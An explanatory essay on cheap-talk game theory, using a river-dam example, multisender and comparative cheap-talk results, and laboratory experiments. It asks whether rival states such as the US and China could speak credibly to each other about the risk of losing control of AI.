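# Multidimensional cheap talk between rival states, and whether they can speak credibly about losing control of AI

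## Why words between rivals carry little information on a single issue

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send, that binds nobody, and that the listener cannot check. Much of what governments tell each other is cheap talk, including private assurances and public warnings with no treaty behind them. Economists built the first formal models of it around 1980, and political scientists later used them to study rival states. In models with a single issue, the listener learns less the further apart the two parties' wishes are, and past a certain point learns nothing. With several issues, the result can change considerably. This matters for whether the United States and China, which compete over artificial intelligence, could believe what each says about the technology's dangers.

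In an invented example, two rival states share a river. The upstream state controls a dam and must decide how much of its spare water to release in a drought. Only the downstream state knows how badly its crops and wells are doing. The downstream state is the sender, which knows something and speaks. The upstream state is the receiver, which listens and then acts. The condition of the crops and wells is the true situation, meaning the facts only the sender knows.

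The upstream state wants to release only as much water as its neighbour needs, but not too little, because a desperate neighbour might fight. The downstream state wants somewhat more than it needs, though not a flood. The size of that margin is the bias, which is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would choose if it knew everything the sender knows.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy and in which beliefs fit behaviour. If the downstream state always says "desperate", for example, the upstream state cannot keep believing that the word indicates a bad year. An equilibrium is influential if different messages lead the receiver to act differently, and the question is whether rivals can have one.

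### One issue, one number

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the problem its standard form in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the version that teachers and applied researchers use most, the true situation is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the river, t is the amount of water that would just meet the downstream state's needs, as a share of what the dam can spare. The sender learns t and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action a, and the two sides bear these losses:

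- receiver's loss: (a − t)²
- sender's loss: (a − t − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal t, and the sender wants it to equal t + b, where the bias b is a positive number that both sides know. Because the losses are squared, a receiver who is unsure of t does best by choosing the average of the values it still thinks possible. With no information, it releases 1/2.

Both sides want a higher action when t is higher, and they disagree only about the level. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model compares them to policymakers who all want lower interest rates in a recession but disagree about how low.

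Exact truth-telling still fails. Suppose b = 1/10 and the true need is 0.5. If the receiver believes every figure, an honest report brings 0.5, but the sender wants 0.6 and so reports 0.6. A receiver who expects this subtracts 0.1 from every figure, and the sender adds another 0.1 to make up for it. In *Comparative Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain how each discount leads to more exaggeration, and more exaggeration to a bigger discount, until the receiver stops listening and chooses the average.

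This holds whatever language the two states use. If any code let the receiver work out t exactly, a sender whose need is t would use the phrase for t + b instead.

The breakdown hurts the sender too. When the receiver ignores it, its average loss is the variance of t plus b², which is about 0.093 for b = 1/10. If it always told the truth and was believed, its loss would be only b², or 0.01. Before the drought, the downstream state would therefore prefer to commit to honesty. Once it has seen its own wells, though, it gains from each exaggeration, and cheap talk is by definition not binding.

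### What a vague message can still convey

Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a message can be meaningful without being precise, so words can carry information even when the sender is slightly biased. If the receiver only ever reacts in a few coarse ways, a small exaggeration is not possible, and the smallest one available may be too big to tempt the sender.

Suppose the downstream state can say only "low need" or "high need". It says "low" when t is below some cutoff c and "high" when t is above it. When the upstream state hears "low", it knows that t lies between 0 and c, so it releases the midpoint, c/2. When it hears "high", it releases (1 + c)/2.

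For this to be an equilibrium, a sender whose need is exactly c must not care which word it uses. Its ideal release is c + b, so that ideal must lie halfway between the two releases on offer:

c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = (1 + 2c)/4

which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two releases are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either release, so it is indifferent between them. A downstream state with a need of 0.2 wants 0.3. It truthfully says "low" because that brings 0.15, while "high" would bring 0.65, far more water than it can use. A state with a need of 0.5 wants 0.6 and truthfully says "high". Every sender in this equilibrium tells the truth about which side of the cutoff its need is on.

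The cutoff is below the middle because "high" has to cover a wide range of needs. The release it brings is then too big for a state with modest needs. In effect, the vagueness of "high" discourages lying, as a penalty otherwise would.

Even this crude exchange benefits both sides. With b = 1/10, the receiver's average loss falls from about 0.083, when it ignores the sender, to about 0.031, and the sender's falls by the same amount.

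More than two messages can work if the bias b is smaller. Take two neighbouring ranges of t, with lengths L and M, that meet at a cutoff c. The receiver's actions are the midpoints, c − L/2 and c + M/2. A sender at the cutoff prefers the action c + b and must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so c + b must be their average, which gives M = L + 4b. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, and together they must fit into a length of 1. This is possible for k ranges only if b is below 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is 1/4 for two ranges, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

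| Bias b | Most messages with different effects | Cutoffs | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 3/10 | 0.031 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.061 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 1/4 the cutoff is zero, so "high" covers every case and gives the receiver no information. A more elaborate scheme would not help, because Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model the sender reveals, in effect, only which range t lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a corrected proof and the theorem stands.

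A sender with a bias of 1/4 wants a quarter of the whole range more than the receiver would grant with full knowledge, which is not an enormous gap. Neighbours who haggle over water might have a smaller bias, but rivals who each want most of the prize probably do not. The model also makes the rivals' problem easier by assuming that both sides know the bias b exactly, whereas real governments argue about each other's motives as much as about the facts.

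### Babbling, and who would want to send the message

In the model, the two sides may fail to communicate even when they could. If the upstream state ignores every message, the downstream state loses nothing by saying the same thing in good years and bad. If the downstream state always says the same thing, the upstream state is right to ignore it. In this babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when the parties have identical interests.

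Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd to expect babbling when the speaker has no reason to lie and both sides share a language. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Farrell and Rabin give the example of a firm, Rayco, with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one undemanding, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling, meaning that she wants Rayco to think her ability is high if and only if it is.

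Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. "My ability is high" still means the same thing, but both kinds of Sally would say it, so Rayco learns nothing from it. With the numbers in this example, Rayco then does best to give every applicant the undemanding job. This hurts the able Sally most. She is telling the truth and would do the demanding job well, but she can't say anything that a less able Sally couldn't also say.

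Rival states also have to judge a message by which kinds of speaker would send it. If every kind would send it, the message carries no information, even if it is true.

If an influential equilibrium exists, there is some reason to expect players to reach it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) adds the assumption that messages have an agreed order, so that a stronger word never signals a lower need. It then eliminates, round by round, strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Under a condition that the river example meets, only the most informative outcome survives. In that outcome, a sender with an upward bias uses only the strongest words available. Inflated diplomatic language can therefore still carry information. For example, a downstream state might say "grave" in a mild year and "catastrophic" in a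 bad one, and an upstream state that knew the code would still learn something.

### A sender who always wants more

Words can carry information in the river example because too much water hurts. Suppose instead that the two states dispute a strip of land, and that the sender's private information is its resolve, or willingness to fight for the land. The more resolve the receiver thinks the sender has, the more land it gives up. The sender wants all of the land whether or not it would fight for it.

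When the sender always wants more land, even coarse messages carry no information. Suppose two messages led the receiver to give up different amounts. The sender would always choose the one that brought more land, whatever the true situation, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the general rule that cheap talk is not credible if there is some action the sender always wants, such as the maximum.

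James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) argues that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements both sides would prefer to the losses and risks of war. One of the two reasons it gives for why rational leaders may still fail to reach them is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If leaders could tell each other the truth and be believed, they would have one less reason to go to war. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act such as moving troops that a bluffing state would find too burdensome to copy.

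This rule has limits, because a state does not always want its rival to think it as resolved as possible. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat changes how other states see the one that makes it. If those states would respond by adjusting their policies, perhaps by arming or looking for allies, a state that cares little about the issue has reason to keep quiet, so a threat does convey some information. In Trager's model, some resolved states also stay silent, and war can follow because they never made their resolve known.

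People may also be more honest than the models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which subjects who could talk did better than the theoretical limit for players who lie whenever it benefits them, which they take as a sign that some people tell the truth against their own interest. It would be rash to count on such honesty between hostile governments, where the people who draft statements answer to superiors who are trying to beat their rivals.

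### Several issues, and loss of control over AI

The argument so far assumes a dispute over a single issue, in which the sender always wants to move the outcome in the same direction. States rarely have only one issue between them. In a separate paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh return to the expert who always prefers the same action, and note that such an expert cannot communicate when the information has a single dimension. With more dimensions, communication can become possible. A listener with two informed speakers can exploit the difference between their biases, and a speaker who has to rank issues against each other cannot exaggerate all of them at once.

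How much can rivals learn from each other's words when several issues are at stake? And are their interests in the loss of control over AI close enough for their words on it to be informative, while they compete for military and economic advantage?

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. This can happen without an AI system taking power for itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could make people lose control without anything else gaining it.

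Experts have not agreed on one definition of losing control of AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on, among other things, whether people could ever regain control. Their own scheme ranges from deviations that are fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" cases that do great damage but that people can still contain at a cost, to a "strict" form as severe as human extinction.

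If losing control of AI means extinction, neither Washington nor Beijing gains from it, so the bias between them, meaning the gap between their interests, should be small. A more limited disaster could fall mostly on one country, and its rival might come out ahead. Even if the two governments agreed about how bad the outcome would be, they could still differ over how much speed to give up to avoid it, which is also a bias.

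Scientists from both countries have found common ground. The steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The document describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But its signatories do not speak for their governments, and a government has no direct way to check how much danger its rival privately sees in the rival's own AI programme.

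## Two informed speakers and the direction on which each agrees with the listener

A government that cannot check what its rival tells it may be able to ask somebody else who knows the same facts. A second informed sender helps only under awkward conditions when one issue is at stake, but with two issues the receiver can in theory work out the whole truth from two senders, even when both want something very different from what it wants.

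### Splitting a disagreement in two

Suppose the dam in the river example also generates electricity, so the upstream state must decide how much water to release and how much power to send. The true situation is a pair of numbers, the downstream state's need for water and its need for power, and the action is the pair of amounts supplied. Each party cares about the excess, the amount supplied minus the amount needed on each issue. The upstream state wants an excess of (0, 0). The downstream state can store water but not power, so it wants (1, 0), which is one unit more water than it needs and exactly the power it needs. Each party's loss is the sum, over the two issues, of the squared difference between the excess it gets and the excess it wants.

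The bias is now an arrow from the receiver's ideal to the sender's. The direction of conflict runs along that arrow, because the sender wants the action shifted that way and the receiver does not. The direction of agreement is the line through the receiver's ideal at right angles to the arrow. When the downstream state is the sender, that line represents the amount of power supplied. If the upstream state starts from the correct supply and sends more or less power, both states are worse off.

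The direction on which a sender and the listener agree can combine both issues. Suppose there is a second sender, an aid agency that works in the downstream state and wants an excess of (1, 1), one unit too much of both water and power. The agency disagrees with the upstream state about each issue. If the upstream state moves one unit of its supply from power to water, so that the excess is (1, −1), the agency gets the extra water it wanted but ends up two units short of the power it wanted, and its loss rises from 2 to 4. Moving one unit the other way raises its loss by the same amount. So the agency agrees with the upstream state about how to divide the total between water and power, though not about how large the total should be.

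The right angle comes from giving both issues equal weight. If the agency counted misses on power three times as heavily as misses on water, it would be indifferent, for small changes, between one unit of power and three of water, and its direction of agreement would be (3, −1).

### How two senders can reveal everything

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that when there is more than one sender and more than one issue, there is almost always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns the true situation exactly, however large the conflict of interest. In the version with two issues and squared losses, both senders must know the true situation, and their ideals must not lie on one line through the receiver's ideal. Ideals at (1, 0) and (1, 1) meet the second condition.

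The method is to let each sender's report move the action only along that sender's own direction of agreement. Say the downstream state needs 3 units of water and 2 of power. The directions of agreement are (0, 1) for the downstream state and (1, −1) for the agency, and the true situation is a combination of them:

(3, 2) = 5 · (0, 1) + 3 · (1, −1)

The upstream state asks the downstream state only for the total need for water and power, which is 5, and asks the agency only for the need for water, which is 3. It then supplies the amount of water the agency reports and makes up the rest of the total with power.

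| Who lies | Reported total | Reported water | Supply (water, power) | Excess | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | downstream state 1, agency 2 |
| Downstream state, upwards | 6 | 3 | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | downstream state 2 |
| Downstream state, downwards | 4 | 3 | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | downstream state 2 |
| Agency, upwards | 5 | 4 | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | agency 4 |
| Agency, downwards | 5 | 2 | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | agency 4 |

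The downstream state would like another unit of water, but its report has no effect on water. If it overstates the total, it gets power it has no use for. The agency can get more water, but only by giving up the same amount of power. A lie of size k raises the downstream state's loss from 1 to 1 + k² and the agency's from 2 to 2 + 2k², so neither gains from lying as long as the other tells the truth.

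The upstream state here gets its water figure from an agency that wants it to release too much water. The agency reports this figure honestly only because somebody else has already fixed the total, so more water would mean less power. If the upstream state instead asked the downstream state about power, where the two agree, and the agency about water, the agency could raise the water supply without losing any power. It would then cut its loss from 2 to 1 by reporting 4.

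This makes Battaglini's own illustration a little awkward. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups presented evidence about health and the car industry presented evidence about jobs, and by one political scientist's account the House learned a good deal. But if the industry's bias was about jobs, the model implies that the House should have believed the industry about health and the environmentalists about jobs, which is close to the reverse of the subjects the lobbies chose.

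### Why the distance between ideals drops out

In the one-issue model of the previous section, a sender with a bias of a quarter of the range could convey nothing. Here the size of the bias has no effect. If the downstream state wanted 100 extra units of water, its loss would be 10,000 if it were honest and 10,000 + k² if it told a lie of size k. The lie adds k² to its loss whatever the size of the bias, because it moves the outcome at right angles to the direction the sender wants.

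Battaglini (1999), an earlier version of the same work, applies this to a puzzle about the US Congress. One-issue models predict that a legislature learns most from committees whose views match the whole chamber's, yet researchers had found that some committees hold very different views. When policy has several dimensions, a committee with extreme views can still inform the chamber if another informed party is biased along a different line.

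The direction of the senders' ideals still matters. If they were (1, 0) and (5, 0), both senders would agree with the upstream state about water, and neither would have a reason to be honest about power. In theory, the ideals need to depart only slightly from a common line, but then small errors in the reports have large effects. Suppose the agency's ideal were (1, 0.01). Its direction of agreement would be (0.01, −1), and the upstream state would have to work out the power supply from two very large numbers that nearly cancel. If the agency misjudged the need for water by 0.01, the upstream state would get the power supply wrong by a full unit. With the agency's ideal at (1, 1), the same misjudgement would shift power by only 0.01.

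### Errors, secret deals and the order of speaking

Two senders can sometimes reveal everything on a single issue as well. If both want too much water, the upstream state can believe whichever figure is lower, and neither sender gains by exaggerating alone. If the senders are biased in opposite directions, they can still reveal everything when the range of possible situations is wide enough compared with their biases. Battaglini finds these equilibria implausible because they depend on how the receiver reacts to conflicting reports. Reports never conflict if everyone behaves as expected, so the theory puts almost no limit on that reaction.

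To test this, Battaglini gives each sender a tiny chance of observing the wrong situation. Conflicting reports then occur, and the receiver has to interpret them sensibly. With one issue, the test rules out every equilibrium in which both senders simply report what they see. The two-issue equilibrium passes because the senders answer different questions and every pair of answers describes a possible situation, so the receiver never has to decide which sender to disbelieve.

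The drawback is that if the agency honestly misjudges the need for water as 4, the upstream state sends (4, 1), and the receiver can't tell from the two reports that anything is wrong.

The senders might also collude. Both would prefer an excess of (1, 0), which would cut the downstream state's loss from 1 to 0 and the agency's from 2 to 1. To get it, they could agree to report a total of 6 and a water need of 4. But once the agency expects the downstream state to report 6, it does better by reporting 3.5, which brings an excess of (½, ½) and halves its loss. The downstream state would then want to report 5.5, and the agency would respond with 3.25. Each round halves the exaggeration, so the reports converge back to 5 and 3.

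Battaglini proves that with squared losses, the honest reports are the only pair that neither sender wants to change, given how the receiver uses them. The proof does not extend to every other kind of loss. It also assumes that the senders cannot enforce their bargain. If they could punish each other for breaking it, they could still deceive the upstream state.

Honest reporting can also fail when the speakers report in turn. Suppose the agency hears the downstream state's report before making its own. The downstream state can report 6, knowing that the agency will answer with 3.5. Each then has a loss of ½, so both prefer this to honesty. Battaglini shows that full revelation is still possible with sequential reports if the two biases are at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be. Governments often speak in public after hearing one another, so this restriction matters in practice.

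The receiver and both senders must also know the direction of each sender's bias, although neither sender needs to know how extreme the other is. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) relax this requirement in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*. Their receiver is unsure about both the direction and the size of each bias and can choose only from a limited set of policies. They prove that whenever full revelation is possible in such a setting, it is also possible with only small punishments for small lies.

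### When one sender is enough for one issue

Without the agency, the downstream state could still tell the truth about how much power it needs. The upstream state would believe that figure and release the average amount of water. Overstating the need for power would bring the downstream state unwanted power and no extra water, so it would have no reason to lie. The upstream state would learn the need for power exactly and nothing about the need for water.

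This works only if news about power does not change the upstream state's estimate of the water shortage. If a high need for power suggested a severe drought, the downstream state would overstate that need to get more water. For this reason, a lone sender usually cannot speak credibly even on the direction where it agrees with the listener.

### Shared facts and limited options

Battaglini's two senders both know the true situation, though they can make rare mistakes. Neither knows anything important that the other does not. This is a strong assumption about rival states, which usually keep their secrets from third parties too. On AI, the second speaker might be a company or a group of scientists, who would know some of what a government knows.

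Researchers disagree about how much harm imperfect knowledge does. Levy and Razin found that full revelation is no longer robust under a different assumption about what the senders observe. But Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, show that if the range of possible situations is large enough, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the senders' errors shrink. Their scheme takes two rounds of talk when each sender sees a slightly blurred version of the truth. Neither result helps a receiver whose two sources know substantially different things.

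The second assumption is that any pair of numbers could be the true situation. In practice, needs cannot be negative and dams can run dry. Suppose the downstream state needs 3 units of water and no power, so an honest report of the total is 3. If the agency reports a water need of 4, the two reports together imply a power need of −1. The upstream state then knows that somebody has lied or made a mistake, but not who. If it believes the water figure and sends no power, the excess is (1, 0) and the lie reduces the agency's loss from 2 to 1.

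In this case the upstream state has a better response: release only 3 units of water and send no power. The agency then gains nothing, and a downstream state that had caused the contradiction by understating the total would lose. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, asked when the receiver always has such a response. Their example is a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would set education spending by the right-wing analyst's report and military spending by the left-wing analyst's, and give healthcare the rest. But the two amounts can add up to more than the budget.

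They give an exact condition for full revelation. Suppose the two senders' reports point to different situations. Either sender could be lying, so the receiver needs an action that neither sender, if it were the liar, would prefer to the outcome of telling the truth. Full revelation is possible if and only if such an action exists for every pair of possible situations.

If the possible situations have no outer limit, the condition always holds, which agrees with Battaglini. If they do have a limit, full revelation is possible when the biases are small compared with the range, and larger biases can only make it harder. When the possible situations form a disc of radius 1, Ambrus and Takahashi show that two senders can reveal everything only if their biases point the same way or neither bias is longer than 1. They conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic results differ mostly because of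 whether the situations have limits, and much less because of the number of issues.

They also consider a stricter requirement, that when two reports nearly match, the receiver's belief should stay close to both. If the range of possible values on the two issues has a smooth edge and the biases point in different directions, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases. Under mild conditions, and if the biases are not exactly opposed, the receiver still learns at least a certain amount in the best equilibrium that does, however large the biases become, which is not guaranteed with a single sender.

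Between rivals, the available actions almost always have limits, and the biases may be large compared with those limits. So even with two well-informed speakers, it is more realistic to expect partial information than full revelation.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, ran eight versions of a simple laboratory game, played for real money, with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The true situation was one of four equally likely combinations of left or right and up or down. Senders saw it and recommended an action, and the receiver then chose one of four actions. In the main version, when the situation was left and up, the receiver earned 50 points for choosing left and up, and each sender earned 20. The first sender would have earned 50 if the receiver had chosen left and down, and the second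 if the receiver had chosen right and up.

The results below come from the last 30 of each session's 50 rounds. In the main version, receivers chose correctly 39% of the time with one sender and 48% with two, compared with 25% for random guessing. Senders in this version were more tempted in situations where their favourite action had nothing in common with the receiver's. They often recommended their own favourite in those situations, and receivers who got conflicting recommendations did not reliably punish them for it.

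Lai and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that each sender always agreed with the receiver about one of the two components. With two senders, the rate of correct choices rose to 73%. With one sender it was 45%, and the messages fitted the special case above. Lone senders told the truth about the component on which they and the receiver agreed, and receivers mostly ignored the rest of the message. Receivers then had to guess the other component, so they could expect to choose correctly at most 50% of the time.

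In another variation, Lai and colleagues went back to the main payoffs but let each sender speak only about its own component. Receivers chose correctly 84% of the time, against 48% when senders could speak about both. The theory predicts full revelation in both cases. Receivers probably did better with the narrower messages because those messages could not give conflicting recommendations.

In the same experiment, Lai and colleagues tested the problem of limited options by removing the situation "right and down". If one sender said "right" and the other said "down", the receiver knew that at least one message was false. To deter lying and make full revelation possible, receivers had to respond to this contradiction with "left and up" at least 80% of the time. They did so 21% of the time. In the situations where senders were most tempted to lie, first senders told the truth 40% of the time,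 down from 89%, and second senders 41%, down from 79%. The share of rounds in which both the messages and the final choice were correct fell from 84% to 50%.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, used a much larger set of situations in an experiment with 249 New York University students. The true situation was a point on each of two circles, marked in whole degrees, which gives 129,600 possibilities. Two senders saw both points and recommended a position on each circle, and the receiver then chose a position on each. Because circles have no edge, no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible situation, which gave Battaglini's equilibrium its best chance of appearing.

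Vespa and Wilson scored the receivers' choices on a scale from 0% (no information) to 100% (perfect knowledge). In the easiest version, each sender was unbiased on one circle and wanted the choice shifted by 60 degrees on the other, so the receiver only had to follow the unbiased sender on each circle. The average score was 77%, and 58 of 240 choices were exactly right. They then rotated the biases while keeping their size about the same, so that each sender was biased on both circles. The score fell to 56% with a partial rotation and 39% with a full one. Only one of the 665 choices in these two versions was exactly right.

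Full revelation was still possible in theory in all three versions. Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts, exaggerating in the direction of their own bias, but their reports became noisier as the biases rotated, which explains up to half of the loss. Much of the rest arose because receivers treated each circle as a separate problem. In the fully rotated version, the receiver should have corrected its choice on one circle by half the gap between the two recommendations on the other. Vespa and Wilson estimate that receivers made almost no such correction.

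The upstream state in the river example would have to subtract the agency's 3 from the downstream state's 5 to find the need for power, which is a comparable step. Playing fifteen rounds as receiver instead of five made no substantial difference in Vespa and Wilson's study. Receivers in Lai and colleagues' study coped better with slanted directions. Their rate of correct choices hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the situations so that the first sender agreed with the receiver along a diagonal. But that study had only four situations, so a receiver could read the answer off a payoff table. Foreign ministries have more time than students and more practice at comparing sources, but they often give different issues to different departments, which could make the same mistake easier to make.

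In laboratory tests with a single issue, the distance between the parties' preferences still matters. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) tested a model in which two biased committee members advise a legislature. Their advice improved the legislature's decisions, but members with more extreme biases were less informative.

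## Ranking issues against each other

A second informed speaker is often unavailable, but a lone sender can still be believable when it has to rank one issue above another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain why in *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007). In one of their examples, a professor recommends students to an employer and would like the employer to hire all of them. The employer learns nothing if she says that every student is excellent, since she would say that of any class. But if she says that one student is better than another, she helps the first only by hurting the second. Comparative cheap talk is a costless statement of this kind, which ranks issues instead of rating each one.

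### Why a ranking is hard to inflate

In this version of the river example, there is no aid agency, and the downstream state is again the only sender. It now wants too much of both water and power. Its need for water, w, and its need for power, p, are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and knowing one does not help anyone guess the other. On each issue the state wants its true need plus a bias b, and it cares equally about the two issues.

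Suppose b = 1. The downstream state then wants at least the maximum of both water and power, whatever its needs. Because this bias is far above 1/4, a statement about either one alone would be uninformative.

Now let the downstream state say only which need is greater. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average and the smaller is 1/3, so the upstream state supplies 2/3 on the issue its neighbour names and 1/3 on the other. If water really is the greater need, the downstream state compares two losses:

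- if it says "water": (2/3 − w − b)² + (1/3 − p − b)²
- if it says "power": (1/3 − w − b)² + (2/3 − p − b)²

The lie cuts the water supply from 2/3 to 1/3, which adds (2/3)(w + b) − 1/3 to the loss. It also raises the power supply from 1/3 to 2/3, which takes (2/3)(p + b) − 1/3 off the loss. The net cost of lying is therefore

(2/3)(w − p)

which is positive whenever water is the greater need. The bias has cancelled. With w = 0.8, p = 0.3 and b = 1, the honest message brings a loss of 2.22 and the lie a loss of 2.55. With b = 100 both losses would be enormous, but the gap between them would still be 1/3. The downstream state would love to have 2/3 of both, but no message brings that.

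The upstream state doesn't need to know how large b is, only that it is the same on both issues. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the listener must know the exact size of the bias.

### Complementarity

The argument relies on complementarity, of which squared losses are a special case. Complementarity means that a player gains at least as much from a higher action on an issue when the true value of that issue is higher. Formally, if u(t, a) is the sender's payoff on one issue with true value t and action a, then for any two actions H > L, the gain u(t, H) − u(t, L) never falls as t rises.

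The proof for two issues is short. Because the receiver has complementarity too, it takes the higher action H on the issue that the sender ranks first and the lower action L on the other. Let the true values be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ the larger. The sender's payoff from the honest ranking, minus its payoff from the reversed one, is

[u(t₁, H) − u(t₁, L)] − [u(t₂, H) − u(t₂, L)]

and complementarity makes this zero or more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove the same for any number of issues, provided that the issues are alike. Each player must have the same payoff function on every issue, and the receiver must start with the same beliefs about each. The true values may be correlated.

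Nothing here requires the sender to have a sensible limit to its wishes. Suppose the land dispute described earlier covers two strips, the state wants all of both, and it values each acre more on the strip it cares about more. Then it can say truthfully which strip that is. (The risk of war, which this model leaves out, is a further consideration for states that might fight.)

The condition can fail between enemies. If an invading army asks a villager which of two bridges is stronger, the army wants to send more of its trucks over the stronger bridge, and the villager wants it to use the weaker one. Because they would rank the bridges in opposite order, the army can learn nothing from the answer. Comparative talk between rivals therefore requires a modest overlap in their interests, in that both must want more done on an issue when the need there is greater.

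### What a longer ranking reveals

A ranking of two issues is crude, but rankings become more precise as the list grows. In the river example, ranking two issues cuts the receiver's average loss per issue from about 0.083 to 0.056. With independent, equally distributed values, the average loss per issue when the sender ranks N of them is 1/(6(N + 1)), whatever the bias.

| Issues ranked | Receiver's average loss per issue |
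|---|---|
| 1 (nothing to compare) | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.008 |
| 99 | 0.002 |

A sender with a bias of 1/10 who speaks vaguely about a single issue reduces the loss to 0.031. Ranking two issues leaves a larger loss, and ranking five leaves a slightly smaller one. With a bias of 1/5, even ranking two issues is better than making a separate vague statement about each. When the bias is very small, rating each issue separately is better than ranking any fixed number of issues.

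Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that as the number of independent, alike issues grows without limit, the complete ranking conveys practically everything the sender knows. The receiver knows in advance how the values are distributed, so an issue's rank reveals its approximate value. For example, if there are 99 issues and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the issue ranked 30th from the bottom has a value of about 0.30, and the error is seldom more than 0.1.

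This depends on the issues being independent. If a common factor moves all of them together, the ranking doesn't reveal it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst who ranks many stocks. Investors learn how the companies compare with each other, but nothing about where the whole market is heading. Similarly, if the downstream state ranked 99 farming districts by how dry they are, the upstream state would learn which district is driest but not whether there is a drought. The overall level is often what a listener most wants to know, and the sender still has just as much reason to exaggerate it.

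### When the issues are not alike

Real issues differ in how much they matter to the sender. Suppose the downstream state has the same bias on water and power but puts more weight on water. It has a reason to say water is the greater need even when power is, and the upstream state knows this and discounts the claim. The two can still reach an equilibrium in which the downstream state names power only when its need for power is much greater than its need for water.

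That adjustment has a limit. In the extreme, the downstream state would name power only when it needs the maximum of power and no water at all. "Power" would then bring 1 unit of power and no water, while "water" would convey almost nothing and bring 1/2 of each. For a state in exactly that situation, naming power reduces its loss on power by b + 1/4 and increases its loss on water by b − 1/4 (for biases above 1/4). It will name power only if

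(weight on power) / (weight on water) > (b − 1/4) / (b + 1/4)

If even this state prefers to say "water", nobody says "power" and the ranking conveys no information. The formula reproduces the two thresholds Chakraborty and Harbaugh report. With biases of 1/2, ranking works when the ratio of the weights is between 1/3 and 3. With biases of 1, the ratio must be between 3/5 and 5/3. The formula also shows that with biases of 10, the ratio must be between about 0.95 and 1.05.

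So the size of the bias, which cancelled out when the issues were alike, matters when they differ. Levy and Razin found conditions under which such differences make talk almost worthless as the conflict grows, though how widely their result applies is disputed.

Biases can also differ across issues. If the weights are equal and the downstream state's bias on water exceeds its bias on power by less than 1/2, it can still rank the issues credibly by saying "power" only when its need for power exceeds its need for water by a fixed margin. If the biases differ by about 0.08, for example, the margin is 0.2. The upstream state supplies 0.73 units of power and 0.27 of water when it hears "power", and 0.39 of power and 0.61 of water when it hears "water". The states need not announce the margin, because an upstream state that knows the downstream state's biases can correct for them.

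With a bigger gap the equilibrium changes character. Chakraborty and Harbaugh work out the case in which the bias is 1 on one issue and 1/4 on the other. In river terms, let the larger bias be on water:

| Message | Water supplied | Power supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "We need little power" | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| "We need a fair amount of power" | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The upstream state learns a lot about the downstream state's need for power and almost nothing about its need for water. Talk about power alone would convey nothing. The downstream state becomes credible on power only when it also talks about water, on which it is extremely biased. It wants water so much that gaining 0.05 of a unit makes up for losing half a unit of power, but only if it really needs little power.

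### Adding issues

If two issues differ too much in weight to be ranked against each other, a third may be close enough to one of them. When every bias equals 1, any two issues can be ranked if the smaller weight is more than 3/5 of the larger. If no neighbouring pair in order of weight meets this condition, each weight is at most 3/5 of the one before. With six issues, the lowest weight would then be less than 0.08 times the highest. So if the most important issue matters at most ten times as much as the least important, any six issues include at least one pair that can be ranked.

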